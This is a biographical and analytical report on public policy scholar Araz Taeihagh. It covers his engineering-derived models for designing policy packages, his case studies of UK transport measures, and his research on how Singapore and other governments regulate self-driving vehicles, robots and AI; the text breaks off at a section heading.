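# Araz Taeihagh: career and research, from policy design to the governance of AI

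## Career: from engineering at Oxford to public policy in Singapore

Araz Taeihagh is a public policy scholar at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, part of the National University of Singapore (NUS). He researches how governments put policies together and how they regulate new technologies, including self-driving vehicles, online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). He came to the subject from engineering, and his early work in particular is hard to follow without knowing that. It treats a policy roughly as a chemical engineer treats a plant. The parts can help or hinder one another, so the designer has to choose them together.

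In this report, a policy measure is a single action a government can take, such as introducing a road charge or building a cycle lane. Policy design means deliberately choosing and combining policy measures to reach stated goals, and the term also refers to the academic study of that work. A socio-technical system is one in which technology, people's behaviour and institutions shape each other, as in urban transport. Governance means the public and private rules, institutions and practices that steer an activity, so it can include a company's terms of service as well as statutes.

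### Training and posts

Taeihagh entered the University of Oxford in 2007 and took a doctorate in the Department of Engineering Science, as a member of New College. The supervisor was René Bañares-Alcántara, who had worked on computer support for designing chemical processes. The thesis, *A Novel Approach for the Development of Policies for Socio-Technical Systems* (2011), presents computer methods for choosing and combining policy measures, with transport as the test case. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, Taeihagh passed the oral examination in December 2011, before Venkat Venkatasubramanian of Columbia University and Ian Thompson of Oxford, and received the degree certificate in March 2012.

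Taeihagh's university profiles begin with Oxford. A biography on OGRX, an online library of governance research, covers the earlier years. The biography dates from Taeihagh's time at Singapore Management University and lists a bachelor's degree in process engineering from Sharif University of Technology in Iran, a master's degree in environmentally sustainable process technology from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and more than ten years' work with engineering firms on chemical, petroleum and construction projects. It is not a university record, and Taeihagh probably supplied the text, but it is consistent with the thesis, which takes its central analogy from process engineering.

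The thesis opens with a defence of engineers who move into policy. Taeihagh begins in 1949, when the engineer turned economist Bill Phillips built a machine that modelled the flow of money through the British economy, and continues with Jay Forrester, who in the late 1950s applied engineering ideas and computers to industrial production and to society more broadly. More engineers followed, partly because governments had to regulate telecommunications, biotechnology and other fields that officials could not master on their own. Problems like climate change also required engineers who would look beyond the hardware, because a technology and the social arrangements around it depend on each other and somebody has to design them together. Taeihagh conceded that even ten or fifteen years earlier most engineers had seen such work as a niche and often had not taken it seriously, and that engineers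 and social scientists used different vocabularies and often distrusted each other's abilities. The passage is partly a young researcher's argument for his own subject, but it also introduces a theme of his later work at the policy schools, much of which is about governments trying to regulate technology that they only partly understand.

From July 2012 to October 2014, Taeihagh held a postdoctoral post at the City Futures Research Centre, an urban policy centre in the Faculty of the Built Environment at the University of New South Wales in Australia, where he worked with Michael Neuman and Bill Randolph. In July 2015 he became an assistant professor of public policy at Singapore Management University (SMU), his first post with public policy in the title. He stayed until December 2017 and has worked at NUS since January 2018.

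Taeihagh changed subjects more gradually than employers. The biography from the SMU years lists three strands of research: shaping policy to accommodate new technologies, studying how those technologies affect the policy process, and changing the way people design and analyse policies, including by means of a computer system for decision-makers. A later profile on the website of NUS's graduate school includes Taeihagh's own statement of interests, which puts the governance of autonomous systems, of AI and data, and of platforms and smart cities first. Decision-support systems, the kind of tool Taeihagh built at the start of the career, come afterwards, under the words "also interested in".

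Alongside the academic posts, Taeihagh has worked as a consultant for more than two decades. A World Economic Forum profile describes the clients, without naming them, as including companies in the Fortune top 10 and top 100, government ministries and multilateral bodies, in energy, the environment, transport and technology. Taeihagh now writes about the political influence of large technology companies, so a reader might reasonably want to know whether any of those companies was ever a client.

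### Present rank

Taeihagh is an associate professor. NUS used the full title "Dean's Chair Associate Professor" in a feature of 12 August 2026, *Big Tech Doesn't Just Build the Tools. It Shapes the Rules*. Many pages still give the old rank. The school's own profile had "Assistant Professor" as late as May 2026, and so does *About Araz Taeihagh*, a profile on Springer Nature's community site that includes awards from 2025. The exact date of the promotion is unclear, but it was no later than May 2026, when Christie Loh listed Taeihagh as "NUS Associate Professor of Public Policy" in that month's issue of SMU's research newsletter.

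### Research groups and grants

Taeihagh listed the Policy Systems Group at the Lee Kuan Yew School as an affiliation on the 2021 article *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. *Governance And Policy Design Lessons For Building Trust In AI*, a project page from Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, names Taeihagh as the group's head but doesn't list its members or budget. An NUS job advertisement, *Postdoctoral Fellow*, sought someone to work with the group's members on a two-year study of AI governance. It called for experience of case research and surveys, and for publications on AI, robots or similar technologies. Its title also mentions online experiments and Delphi, a method in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds. None of these is an engineering method, so it is unclear whether a graduate of the 2011 thesis project would have qualified.

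That post belonged to the project on trust in AI, which Taeihagh leads as principal investigator. The plan is first to define trust in AI and survey the public in Singapore, Seoul and Tokyo about their trust in the technology and in government to manage its risks. The researchers then ask experts which policy measures would keep AI safe and trustworthy. An online experiment in Singapore tests which institutions and regulatory arrangements would raise respondents' trust in high-risk uses such as surgery, law enforcement and the courts, and the last phase turns the results into recommendations. By April 2024 Khanal, Pande and Taeihagh were presenting a comparison of three Asian cities at a conference in Beijing. AI Singapore presents trust as a key condition for the adoption and spread of AI, and lists "efficient adoption" among the project's expected benefits. The project therefore starts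 from the assumption that more adoption is desirable, though it could still find that people have good reason to distrust a system.

Taeihagh is also a principal investigator at the Centre for Trusted Internet and Community at NUS, and has links with NUS Cities and the university's Centre for Computational Social Science and Humanities. His work on large technology companies comes partly from the internet centre. On a research poster for *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh thanked two public funders: the Ministry of Education, for a Tier 3 grant from its Academic Research Fund, and the National Research Foundation, which funds the AI Singapore programme. They did not say who led the ministry's grant, so it may not have been Taeihagh's own.

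A larger project, this time led by SMU, began in 2026. The geographer Orlando Woods heads *Inclusive AI Governance in Southeast Asian Cities*, a four-year programme funded by the Ministry of Education, and Taeihagh is one of six co-principal investigators. According to SMU Urban Institute's *Major Research Grant Awarded* (2026), the team will study how people design, govern and experience AI systems in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok, Jakarta, Ho Chi Minh City and Manila. Loh reports that researchers will collect up to 3,000 survey responses in each city, conduct about 1,320 interviews in all, and follow two or three publicly deployed AI systems per city from policy idea and purchase to daily use. Woods told Loh it was "a very real concern" that findings from the first two years could be irrelevant by the fourth. The team will therefore concentrate on the setting in which officials and residents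 use AI, since any particular system will soon be out of date. The institute calls AI a "socio-technical challenge", a phrase close to the language of Taeihagh's thesis fifteen years earlier.

### Teaching, journals and committees

Taeihagh co-chaired the PhD programme in public policy at the Lee Kuan Yew School from 2020 to 2022 and chaired it from 2022 to 2023.

Taeihagh's journal work is mainly on editorial boards. *About Araz Taeihagh* lists nine journals. Four are about public policy and regulation: *Policy Design and Practice*, *Regulation & Governance*, *Journal of Economic Policy Reform* and *Policy and Society*. Three cover the technical fields in which Taeihagh has worked: *AIMS Energy*, *Transport Reviews* and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. The other two, *Frontiers of Political Science* and *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, are broader.

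A board member typically advises a journal and reviews for it. A board seat on its own is therefore a lighter responsibility than the role of an editor, who decides what the journal publishes, or a guest editor, who does so for a single themed issue. *About Araz Taeihagh* also reports more than 222 verified peer reviews for 65 journals and 787 "verified editor records", which suggests substantial work on other people's manuscripts beyond reviewing. Of the 51 journal articles in Taeihagh's selected list at NUS, which runs from 2009 to 2024, 14 appeared in these nine journals. Such overlap is common in a specialised field, and the profiles give no dates for the board seats, so it is unclear which articles preceded them.

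Taeihagh co-chairs the International Political Science Association's research committee on comparative public policy (RC30). The World Economic Forum gave his term as 2023 to 2025, but the newer Springer Nature profile describes the role in the present tense and gives no end date. From 2019 to 2023 he was an elected member of the College of the International Public Policy Association. His appointment closest to government is at AI Singapore, on the governance side of its scientific committee, for the terms 2023–2025 and 2025–2027. He therefore advises a programme that has also funded some of his research.

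### Collaborators

Taeihagh wrote nearly all of the work with co-authors, who change with the subject. At Oxford, Taeihagh worked with Bañares-Alcántara and with Moshe Givoni of the university's Transport Studies Unit. Givoni met Taeihagh about every two weeks and contributed the knowledge of transport that an engineering department lacked. The three published together in 2013 and 2014, after Taeihagh had moved to Australia. The selected list has no journal article with Neuman or Randolph.

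In 2015, Taeihagh published a few papers with J. Prpić and J. Melton on crowdsourcing, the practice of putting a task to a large open group of people online. After moving to NUS, Taeihagh soon began writing with more people. Hazel Lim co-wrote three articles on self-driving vehicles in 2018 and 2019. Si Ying Tan has been the most frequent co-author, with about ten articles on subjects from care robots to smart cities. Taeihagh also worked with Lili Li on China's energy policy and the effects of physical distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, and with Devyani Pande on autonomous systems in Singapore. Output peaked in 2021, when 15 of the 51 listed articles were published.

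In the same period, Taeihagh worked with two senior scholars, M. Ramesh and Michael Howlett, and wrote with them in 2021 on the regulation of disruptive technologies. He had learned the basic model of the field from their work as an engineering student. The diagram of the policy process in his doctoral thesis adapts one that Howlett and Ramesh published in 1995.

Taeihagh's main partners in the most recent work are Shaleen Khanal of the Centre for Trusted Internet and Community and Hongzhou Zhang of Nanyang Technological University. The three published four articles together in 2024, two on AI policy in China and Singapore and two on the power of large technology companies, and another on those companies in 2026. Martin de Jong of Erasmus University Rotterdam co-wrote articles with Taeihagh from 2018 to 2024 and is a collaborator on the trust project. Taeihagh has also held a visiting associate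 professorship at Erasmus, separate from the rank at NUS. A few papers are still technical, including a 2024 review with F. Abbas of methods for generating and detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video.

### Awards and citation rankings

Most of the honours in the profiles reflect how often other researchers cite Taeihagh's work. A yearly study by Stanford University and the publisher Elsevier placed Taeihagh in the top 2% of scientists worldwide for annual citation impact in each year from 2021 to 2025, and for lifetime impact from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 the lifetime ranking was for energy, not for AI or public policy. The distinction is not rare at the school, where four faculty members made the list in 2021 and nine in 2025.

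ScholarGPS, a commercial ranking service, placed Taeihagh 3rd in the world in governance, 10th in public policy and 4th in "autonomous robots" for the five years before 2025. Taeihagh's articles on autonomous robots are about how governments should regulate them and whether people accept them, so the service appears to sort papers by topic and count policy articles alongside engineering ones. A year earlier it placed Taeihagh 11th in governance and 14th in autonomous robots, a large change for a measure that covers five years at a time. These rankings do not measure whether the findings are right or whether any government has acted on them. Literature reviews also tend to attract more citations than other articles, and Taeihagh has written many.

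*Transport Reviews* gave its 2020 best paper award to Taeihagh and Lim's article on governing autonomous vehicles. In April 2020, Elsevier selected 50 papers on energy research for the fiftieth anniversary of Earth Day, including Taeihagh's article with Li on four decades of Chinese energy policy, which had appeared in Elsevier's own journal *Applied Energy*. The Lee Kuan Yew School gave Taeihagh its Research Excellence Award every year from 2019 to 2022 and in 2024.

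## Computer models for designing policies

Transport planners usually have many possible measures to choose from. One study listed 123 ways to cut the UK's transport emissions, and another listed 142 measures for walking and cycling in cities. In the 2011 thesis, Taeihagh examined how planners choose from such lists. They do it by hand, and because there is too much to take in, they tend to look closely at a few options and ignore the rest. By 2011, many researchers were recommending policy packages, which are sets of measures that work together towards one or more goals. Packages make the problem far larger because each measure can be included or left out, so even 38 measures allow about 275 billion packages. Most of these would be useless, but there are too many for planners to identify the useful ones by hand.

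Most existing software for transport planners compared options already proposed, for instance by adding up their costs and benefits. Taeihagh wanted to help with the earlier step of coming up with the options, and took the idea from chemical engineering.

Taeihagh compares a policy measure to a piece of equipment in a chemical plant, and a package of measures to a flowsheet, the engineer's plan for which equipment to use and how to connect it. Because a very large number of flowsheets are possible, engineers alternate between synthesis, in which they generate candidates using methods that the profession has tested over decades, and simulation, in which they predict how each candidate would perform. The predictions guide the next round of synthesis. Policymakers already had simulators, but they had no comparable methods of synthesis.

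Taeihagh built only the synthesis half of this loop. The software generates policy packages and gives them a rough first screening. Predicting their effects was left to other models, and Taeihagh described linking the software to such models as future work in the thesis. This matters for the analogy because chemical engineers use the simulator to find out when a clever flowsheet is a bad one. Taeihagh also accepted that many factors in policy are hard to measure and that no single package is best.

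### Five relations between measures

The method begins with a library of measures and an estimate of each one's properties, such as cost and effectiveness. Experts then decide how the measures in each pair affect each other. Considering only pairs keeps the task manageable, since 38 measures form only 703 pairs, but the data omit any effect that appears only when three measures are combined.

For each pair the experts choose one of five relations, or none:

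- **Precondition:** measure A can succeed only if measure B is successfully in place beforehand.
- **Facilitation:** A works better once B has achieved its result, but A can go ahead without B.
- **Synergy:** A and B each make the other work better.
- **Potential contradiction:** under some circumstances, A and B produce conflicting results or incentives.
- **Contradiction:** A and B always conflict.

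Preconditions and facilitations run in one direction, while the other relations hold both ways. Taeihagh could have treated synergy as two facilitations, but kept it separate because it marks pairs that are especially valuable to the policy as a whole.

A small example, not taken from the thesis, shows how the experts' answers fit into a matrix. A city wants less traffic in its centre and is considering a road charge, number-plate cameras, extra buses and free parking. In the table, P stands for precondition, F for facilitation, S for synergy, PC for potential contradiction and C for contradiction. P means that the measure in the column is a precondition for the measure in the row, and F means that the column measure facilitates the row measure.

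| | Road charge | Cameras | Extra buses | Free parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Road charge** | | P | S | C |
| **Cameras** | | | | |
| **Extra buses** | S | F | | PC |
| **Free parking** | C | | PC | |

The road charge needs the cameras, because the city cannot otherwise tell who has driven in. The extra buses run better with cameras to keep cars out of the bus lanes, but they can run without them. Suppose the city picks the charge and the buses without the cameras. This package won't work, even though the two measures strengthen each other. The city has to add the cameras or give up the charge.

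### From ranking to packages

Taeihagh next ranked the measures, to help planners decide where to start. Each measure receives a weighted score:

score of measure k = Σ wⱼ × cₖⱼ / Σᵢ cᵢⱼ + Σ wⱼ × (1/cₖⱼ) / Σᵢ (1/cᵢⱼ)

Here cₖⱼ is the value of measure k on criterion j, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The first part covers criteria where higher values are better, such as effectiveness. The second part covers criteria where lower values are better, such as cost, so it uses reciprocals. The sums over i include every measure in the library, so each measure's score is relative to the rest.

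The method works much like ordinary scoring methods, but it adds the cost and implementation time of a measure's preconditions to the measure's own. In the illustration, suppose the road charge costs 2, the cameras 3, the buses 4 and free parking 2, and cost has a weight of 40%. On its own, the charge scores about 0.126 for cost. Including the cameras raises its cost to 5 and lowers that score to 0.062.

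The last stage is an agent-based model, a computer simulation made of many small programs, or agents, that each follow their own rules. Taeihagh's agents only put packages together and do not learn, whereas researchers often use such models to imitate people or firms. An agent starts from a highly ranked measure and adds its preconditions, then the preconditions of those. It then adds the highest-ranked measure that has a synergy or facilitation with something already in the package, and repeats the process. Another agent scores the packages after every round. The user can change the weights, add or remove measures by hand, and set the penalty for packages that contain a potential contradiction.

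### Cutting the UK's transport emissions

The first case study used the 123 measures from *Visioning and Backcasting for UK Transport Policy*, a project on how the country could cut carbon dioxide emissions from transport by 60% by 2030. Forecasts at the time showed emissions rising from 39 million tonnes of carbon in 1990 to 52 million in 2030. Taeihagh recorded 1,054 relations among the measures: 790 facilitations, 158 preconditions, 70 synergies, 35 potential contradictions and one outright contradiction. Of these relations, the main ranking used only the preconditions. A measure's cost, effectiveness and implementation time made up 80% of its score, and its position in the network of preconditions made up the other 20%.

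Enforcement and monitoring ranked first, followed by integrated planning and fuel quality standards. All three were fairly cheap and quick, and many other measures depended on them. Enforcement was a precondition for 14. Better bus services and priority for cyclists ranked last, mainly because they are hard to start with when they need so much else first. Their low ranking doesn't mean that they do little for the climate.

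The calculation also puts measures with preconditions at a slight disadvantage. It adds the cost of the preconditions to a measure but leaves out what they achieve, because Taeihagh found that effect too hard to quantify. And if five measures need the same cameras, the ranking counts the full cost of the cameras against each measure, although a city would buy them only once.

Taeihagh also ran an algorithm that finds clusters of closely connected measures. One cluster in the synergy network contained ten measures, including pedestrian streets, cycle priority, low-emission zones and car-free housing. The original project had spread these ten across three packages. The method is good at finding such overlooked combinations, although a planner still has to judge whether they make sense.

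Taeihagh first tested how mistakes in the relations would affect the ranking, using 10,000 simulations that each altered 32 relations at random, about 3% of the total. On average, fewer than four of the 123 measures moved by more than 10 places, and fewer than two moved by more than 20. Taeihagh concluded that the ranking was robust. The test was probably less demanding than it sounds, though, because about three-quarters of the relations that the program added were facilitations, which the main ranking ignored. Random errors also tend to cancel out, whereas experts who trained together may all make the same mistake.

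Changing the weights also had a modest effect. When Taeihagh raised or lowered the weight of a single criterion by 10%, at most three measures moved by more than 20 places. Changing the balance between a measure's own properties and its network position by the same amount moved fewer than eight that far. The largest effect came from reducing preconditions to 80% of the score so that other relations counted too, which moved 12 measures by more than 20 places. Smaller shifts could still matter to anyone who plans to fund only the top ten, and the weights chosen by, for example, a finance ministry and a cycling charity would differ by much more than 10%.

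### Walking and cycling in cities

For the second case, transport specialists at Oxford picked 38 of the 142 measures from a UK research project on walking and cycling in 2030. This time each measure was scored from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Five concerned performance: cost, effectiveness, time to implement, delay before any effect, and how long the effect lasts. The other three were technical complexity, institutional complexity and "public unacceptability". Taeihagh ranked the measures separately on each group of criteria, so that a high score for performance could not hide the difficulty of getting a measure adopted.

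Counting preconditions changed the order a good deal, as a few of the 38 measures show:

| Measure | Performance rank, on its own | Performance rank, with preconditions | Ease of implementation, with preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-wide 20 mph limit | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Protected funds for walking and cycling | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Green belt | 7 | 3 | 27 |
| Cycle lanes against one-way traffic | 1 | 11 | 22 |
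| Limits on private car ownership | 2 | 17 | 36 |
| Set hours for freight deliveries | 9 | 33 | 30 |

The speed limit rose to first place largely because it required no other measures. Wider pavements ranked 12th for performance but were a precondition for six other measures, which a planner who looked only at the ranking could easily have missed.

Taeihagh then let five agents build packages over three rounds. One began with the green belt and added limits on car ownership because the two had a synergy. The limits required a network of walking and cycling routes and accessible public transport, which led the agent to add protected funds, cycle paths and wider pavements. The speed limit brought the package to eight measures. Its performance score rose sharply in the second round and fell in the third, while its complexity rose throughout, so a planner could see roughly when to stop adding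 measures. Two other agents started from different measures and ended with identical packages.

Larger changes to the weights affected the result. With cost at 40% of the performance score, a package of protected funds alone scored about as well as the eight-measure one. When Taeihagh halved the weight of cost and raised that of total effect from 40% to 70%, the single measure scored lower than the eight-measure package. Which package looks better therefore depends on how much someone wants to spend, which the software cannot determine.

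### Evidence and uptake

A model of this kind can check a plan for consistency by showing that a package lacks a precondition, contains a conflict or leaves out a measure that would support the others. It can do this across more measures than a person can keep in mind. It does not show whether the package would get more people cycling. The relations between measures are expert judgements, and if the experts wrongly believe that one measure helps another, the software's results will reflect that mistake.

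Taeihagh acknowledged that the model was hard to validate. Comparing its results with reality would have meant carrying out the policies and waiting two decades, and there was no similar model to compare it with, so he relied on expert opinion. The specialists at Oxford's Transport Studies Unit agreed with the approach and said it had raised aspects of the measures they had not considered. They had also chosen the 38 measures and set the weights for the second case, so their approval is weaker evidence than approval from outsiders would have been.

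The thesis lists other limits. Every relation of a given type counts equally, however strong it is. The software handles one type of goal at a time and includes only measures that directly affect that goal. It also assumes that the people involved have settled their differences before anyone enters the data. It doesn't record the scale of a measure, so a bicycle hire scheme for one district looks the same as one for the whole city.

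Reading Borough Council looked at the method while working on its transport plan, and Taeihagh and colleagues held a workshop there in September 2011. The thesis also includes an analysis for an unnamed mid-sized city, with criteria such as funding risk and political or community support. Neither is evidence that a government adopted a policy package because of the software.

Researchers took up the method more readily. An EU project on combining transport policies used it, as did the UK project on walking and cycling. *Network-centric policy design* (Taeihagh, 2017) lists several later studies, some of which merged the five relations into two or three. Champalle, Ford and Sherman kept all five in their 2015 work on how Arctic communities in Canada could adapt to climate change, which supports Taeihagh's view that the method can work outside transport. The other users included Givoni, who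 had helped with the thesis, and Givoni's co-authors.

The 2017 article also extends the method to policies already in force. Governments often add new measures without removing old ones, or change their goals but not their measures. Mapping the measures and goals can reveal the resulting conflicts and help officials decide whether to patch the old policy or design a new package. Taeihagh conceded that this requires analytical skills many governments lack, and that changing practice would meet political and institutional barriers.

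### Does policy design leave out politics?

Some political scientists doubt that anyone designs policy the way an engineer designs a plant. They criticize policy design research in general, and mostly scholars such as Howlett, but much of their criticism also applies to Taeihagh's models.

Colebatch (2018), in *The idea of policy design*, argues that policy comes out of continuing negotiation among many participants who see the problem differently, often with no clear moment of decision. Officials may commission expert reports after they have made up their minds, to show that they acted properly. On this view, talk of "design" mainly makes the outcome look reasoned. Turnbull (2018), in *Policy design*, adds that technical methods attract political legitimacy whether or not the policy works, since a public manager first has to be seen to act. The thesis ranks 123 measures and reports the top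 and bottom scores to five decimal places, which could help provide that legitimacy.

Cairney (2021), in *The Politics of Policy Design*, emphasises how little governments control. Researchers work out what a good policy would require and then assume that someone at the centre can deliver it. Cairney's examples include public health programmes that try to bring health into every area of policy. South Australia was sincerely committed to this, but its results fell far short of its plans, partly because other government policies worked against it. Cairney still considers design research useful, but expects it to clarify political choices more often than it settles them.

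Taeihagh's 2017 article came out before all three, but parts of it bear on the objection. Taeihagh recommends that experts classify the relations individually and then compare their answers in a group, where they can find errors and argue about doubtful cases. The article also describes software that looks for packages on which people with different preferences could compromise. Taeihagh proposes mapping the people and organisations behind each measure, so that a planner could see which measures would survive a shift in power. Nair and Taeihagh (2017) wrote in a conference paper, *Preparing for socio-technical transitions*, that a solution must be politically acceptable as well as technically capable, and that conflicting pressures frustrate attempts to weigh options systematically.

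Taeihagh considered politics, but it is less clear whether the models can represent it. Group classification helps when experts disagree about how two measures interact, but a motorist and a cyclist may agree about that and still want different policies. The search for compromise addresses such conflicts more directly, provided that it includes the preferences of the people with most at stake. The thesis represents politics mainly as a score from 1 to 5 that an analyst assigns to a measure. Limits on car ownership scored 5 for public unacceptability, but an agent still added them to its package because it selected measures by rank and synergy. The separate complexity score flagged the problem but could not show who would object or what they might accept instead.

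The criticisms made by Colebatch, Turnbull and Cairney apply most strongly to anyone who treats the software's output as a decision. Taeihagh repeatedly described the software as an aid to policymakers, who would make the final choice, and most of the criticisms do not undermine that modest use. A council that already wants more cycling, for example, could still benefit from learning that its favourite measure depends on three others.

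### Crowdsourcing

The method takes a lot of expert time. A library of 123 measures contains 7,503 pairs, and in the second case Taeihagh partly dealt with this by cutting the library to 38 measures. Crowdsourcing, the subject of the papers with Prpić and Melton, was another possible solution. In the 2017 article, written at Singapore Management University, Taeihagh suggests that online crowds could propose measures, collect information about them, classify the relations between them and assess the finished packages. Crowdsourcing might also involve more citizens in this stage of policymaking, in which they had traditionally had little part.

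The choice of platform affects who answers. According to Taeihagh, competitions mainly attract experts and online labour markets mainly attract non-experts, while open collaboration attracts both but takes effort to sustain. A larger crowd is not necessarily wiser, and Taeihagh called for psychological research on how to gather many judgements without groupthink.

Governments had hardly used crowdsourcing to design policy. Prpić and colleagues called for experiments on what expert and non-expert crowds could contribute at different stages of policymaking. In his thesis, Taeihagh had used the computer as a tool for studying transport policy, but with crowdsourcing he also had to study the technology itself, including whom it reached and how far a government could rely on the crowd's answers.

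## Reviews and case studies of how governments regulate new technology

After moving to NUS in 2018, Taeihagh largely stopped building tools and began to study what governments were already doing. Policy measures in his thesis were entries in a library that a planner might combine. His later articles usually examine measures in statutes, draft bills or official guidelines, using those documents, press reports and other researchers' work as evidence. His subject also changed from transport planning to self-driving vehicles, then to robots and drones, and then to AI in general.

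### Self-driving vehicles in nine jurisdictions

In *Governing autonomous vehicles*, Taeihagh and Lim (2018) examined the risks self-driving vehicles create and how governments were responding. They considered only the two highest of five levels of automation, at which vehicles are fully autonomous. They searched four academic databases for research published since 2000, then looked for laws, bills and rules in Australia, China, the EU, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Most of the technology's development had taken place in these jurisdictions, so the comparison offers little evidence about governments that had shown no interest in the vehicles.

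The article covers five risks. The first is safety, since machine error can replace human error, and pedestrians who feel safe may take less care. Liability becomes unclear when nobody is driving, because the fault might lie with the owner, the manufacturer, a supplier or a programmer. Collecting location data threatens privacy, and hackers could take control of the vehicles. The last risk, "industry influence", is mainly the loss of work for drivers and mechanics. Taeihagh and Lim left out congestion, land use and the environment because governments had paid them too little attention. That is reasonable in a study of government responses, but the five risks are not necessarily the most serious ones.

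They classified the responses by adapting a scheme that Taeihagh had developed with Li and de Jong. A government that takes no specific action has a "no-response" strategy. Prevention means trying to avoid the risk altogether, for instance by banning tests on certain routes. Control means accepting the risk and limiting it with formal rules. Toleration means preparing the system to cope with a wide range of situations, for instance by settling in advance who pays after different kinds of accident. Adaptation means improving the government's own ability to respond to surprises, often by making decisions with the people affected. The results also include "light control", mostly for voluntary guidelines and early steps towards regulation. The table groups the results by strategy, so a government that combined two strategies for the same risk appears in two rows.

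| Strategy | Safety | Liability | Privacy | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No response** | South Korea | China, EU, South Korea, US | | Australia, Germany, Japan, South Korea |
| **Prevention** | China, Japan | | | |
| **Light control** | Australia, China, EU, UK, US | Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore | Australia, Germany, South Korea, UK | EU |
| **Control** | Germany, Singapore | Germany | China, EU, Germany, Japan, Singapore, US | China, Singapore, US |
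| **Toleration** | | UK | | |
| **Adaptation** | Australia | | Australia | Singapore, UK |

The main finding is that most governments avoided strict rules because they wanted the industry to grow. The UK's code of practice for testing had no legal force, and the government hoped to make the country a centre for such tests. Japan was stricter and required a licensed driver in the vehicle. China kept test vehicles off real roads until it had a system for granting exemptions, even though it wanted to lead the world in the technology. Baidu and the carmaker Geely urged the Chinese government to write its testing rules faster. It seems that companies don't always want fewer rules, and may want a rule soon if testing is illegal until the rule permits it.

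The UK and Germany had gone furthest on liability. The UK plan made insurers automatically liable for accidents caused by insured self-driving vehicles, so that victims would get compensation sooner. Germany required a black box to record each journey and made the manufacturer responsible for an accident if the system was in control and its failure was the main cause. The German law gave drivers an "adequate time reserve" before they had to take over, but did not define how long that was. Most governments had done nothing about jobs, but Singapore had begun retraining programmes, which were easier to offer in a country short of bus drivers.

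The table is a useful overview, but some of its entries depend on generous or strict readings. It covers four risks in nine jurisdictions, and nine of the 36 entries are "no response". Notes to five of those nine record some activity, such as a coordinating council in South Korea and steps by most US states on liability. Singapore's "adaptation" entry for cybersecurity rests partly on the government's hope that the country would become a leading seller of security services, but it is not obvious how this industrial ambition would help Singapore recover from an attack on its vehicles.

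Reviews that cover pending legislation also risk misreporting it. For the US entries on privacy and cybersecurity, Taeihagh and Lim rely heavily on the SPY Car Act, which they describe as enacted in one passage and introduced in another. It never became law. Without it, the American approach to vehicle cybersecurity consisted mostly of voluntary guidelines, which they class as light control elsewhere in the table. The UK bill they describe as passed had lapsed before the 2017 election, although Parliament enacted its insurance provisions in a new act in July 2018.

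### Singapore as a test case

Singapore had some of the clearest binding rules in the comparison, and Taeihagh returned to it repeatedly. A 2017 amendment to its Road Traffic Act recognised that a vehicle need not have a human driver. Developers had to pass a safety assessment and prepare for accidents before testing on roads. Tests still required a human driver by default, but the Land Transport Authority could waive this for a vehicle that performed well, and better vehicles could move on to more complex roads. The transport minister could set design standards and obtain trial data. These rules formed a regulatory sandbox, a setting in which companies try out a technology under special rules while the regulator watches. It was to last five years.

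Tan and Taeihagh studied the same policy in more depth in 2021, and an article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) recounts their findings. In the early 2010s, regulators watched developments abroad but took no concrete steps. Singapore later set up a test centre, CETRAN, and introduced a set of voluntary standards, Technical Reference 68. Tan and Taeihagh concluded that Singapore had combined prescriptive rules with experiments. They credited its speed to political will, cooperation between agencies, an open business environment and high "policy capacity" (roughly, a government's ability to make policy and carry it out).

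The school's article presents this experience as a "playbook" for other fast-growing Asian cities, but the study it draws on gives some reason for caution. Another city could easily open a sandbox but lack the staff to supervise it. Singapore had all the favourable conditions at once, so its case cannot show which were necessary. A single case is better at showing the order of events and that a government can operate such an arrangement.

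In *Governing the adoption of robotics and autonomous systems in long-term care*, Tan and Taeihagh (2021) next applied the approach to robots that help look after older people, a technology that appeals to Singapore because its population is ageing. They kept the concerns of the vehicle study and added a sixth type of strategy, precaution. Care robots also raised ethical questions that hardly arise with vehicles. For example, a robot might prevent a fall by restricting a patient's movements, but this would take away some of the patient's dignity and freedom. In *Governance of artificial intelligence*, Taeihagh (2021) introduces this study alongside one by Dickinson and colleagues on care robots in Australia and New Zealand. Dickinson and colleagues interviewed policymakers, care providers, robot suppliers and technology experts, and found that the robots created dilemmas, such as the one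 between a patient's independence and surveillance. Classifying a government's strategy as control, for example, does not settle how the government should resolve such dilemmas.

In 2023 Pande and Taeihagh extended the work to drones and to industrial, healthcare and military robots. They emphasised that such systems change their behaviour as they interact with people, so nobody can write a complete set of rules in advance. Singapore's provisional standards for personal care robots deal with this by listing foreseeable hazards, while accepting that users will also use the robots in other ways. The organisations that design, make and operate the robots contributed to the standards that apply to them. This gives regulators expertise but also lets companies influence their own obligations.

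In another 2023 study, Tan, Taeihagh and Pande examined why organisations do not share the data that autonomous systems need. They identified technical, motivational, economic, political, legal and ethical barriers, and recommended more data sharing within sandboxes. They thought public-private collaboration could address the motivational barriers, but that the ethical ones would need separate analysis.

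In *Investigating User Acceptance of Autonomous Systems*, Pande and Taeihagh (2021) added questions of governance to the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a standard model of why people take up a technology. In the version they published in 2024, people in Singapore said they were more willing to use autonomous systems if they expected them to be useful and easy to use, if other people influenced them to do so, and if they trusted the government to govern the systems. They were less willing if they thought the systems were risky. The study measured intentions, which people do not always act on, and it does not show where the trust came from. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy argues that Singapore's visible testing and standards are designed to earn trust, but residents may have trusted their government long before it introduced these measures.

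Taeihagh's 2024 work with Khanal and Zhang examined AI policy in China and Singapore. *Hungary and AI* (2025) summarises an account by Khanal and colleagues of Singapore's lead in AI, which begins with the government's plans in the 1980s to computerise the whole country. Digital infrastructure, a unified government and technically trained people later made a national AI strategy possible. The government launched the AI Singapore programme in 2017 and published a Model AI Governance Framework, with detailed ethical guidance for companies, in January 2019. In July 2025 it added a sandbox in which firms can test AI systems against governance standards. If the account is right, a city starting now would lack the roughly forty years of preparation that preceded the sandbox.

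### Why rules fall behind

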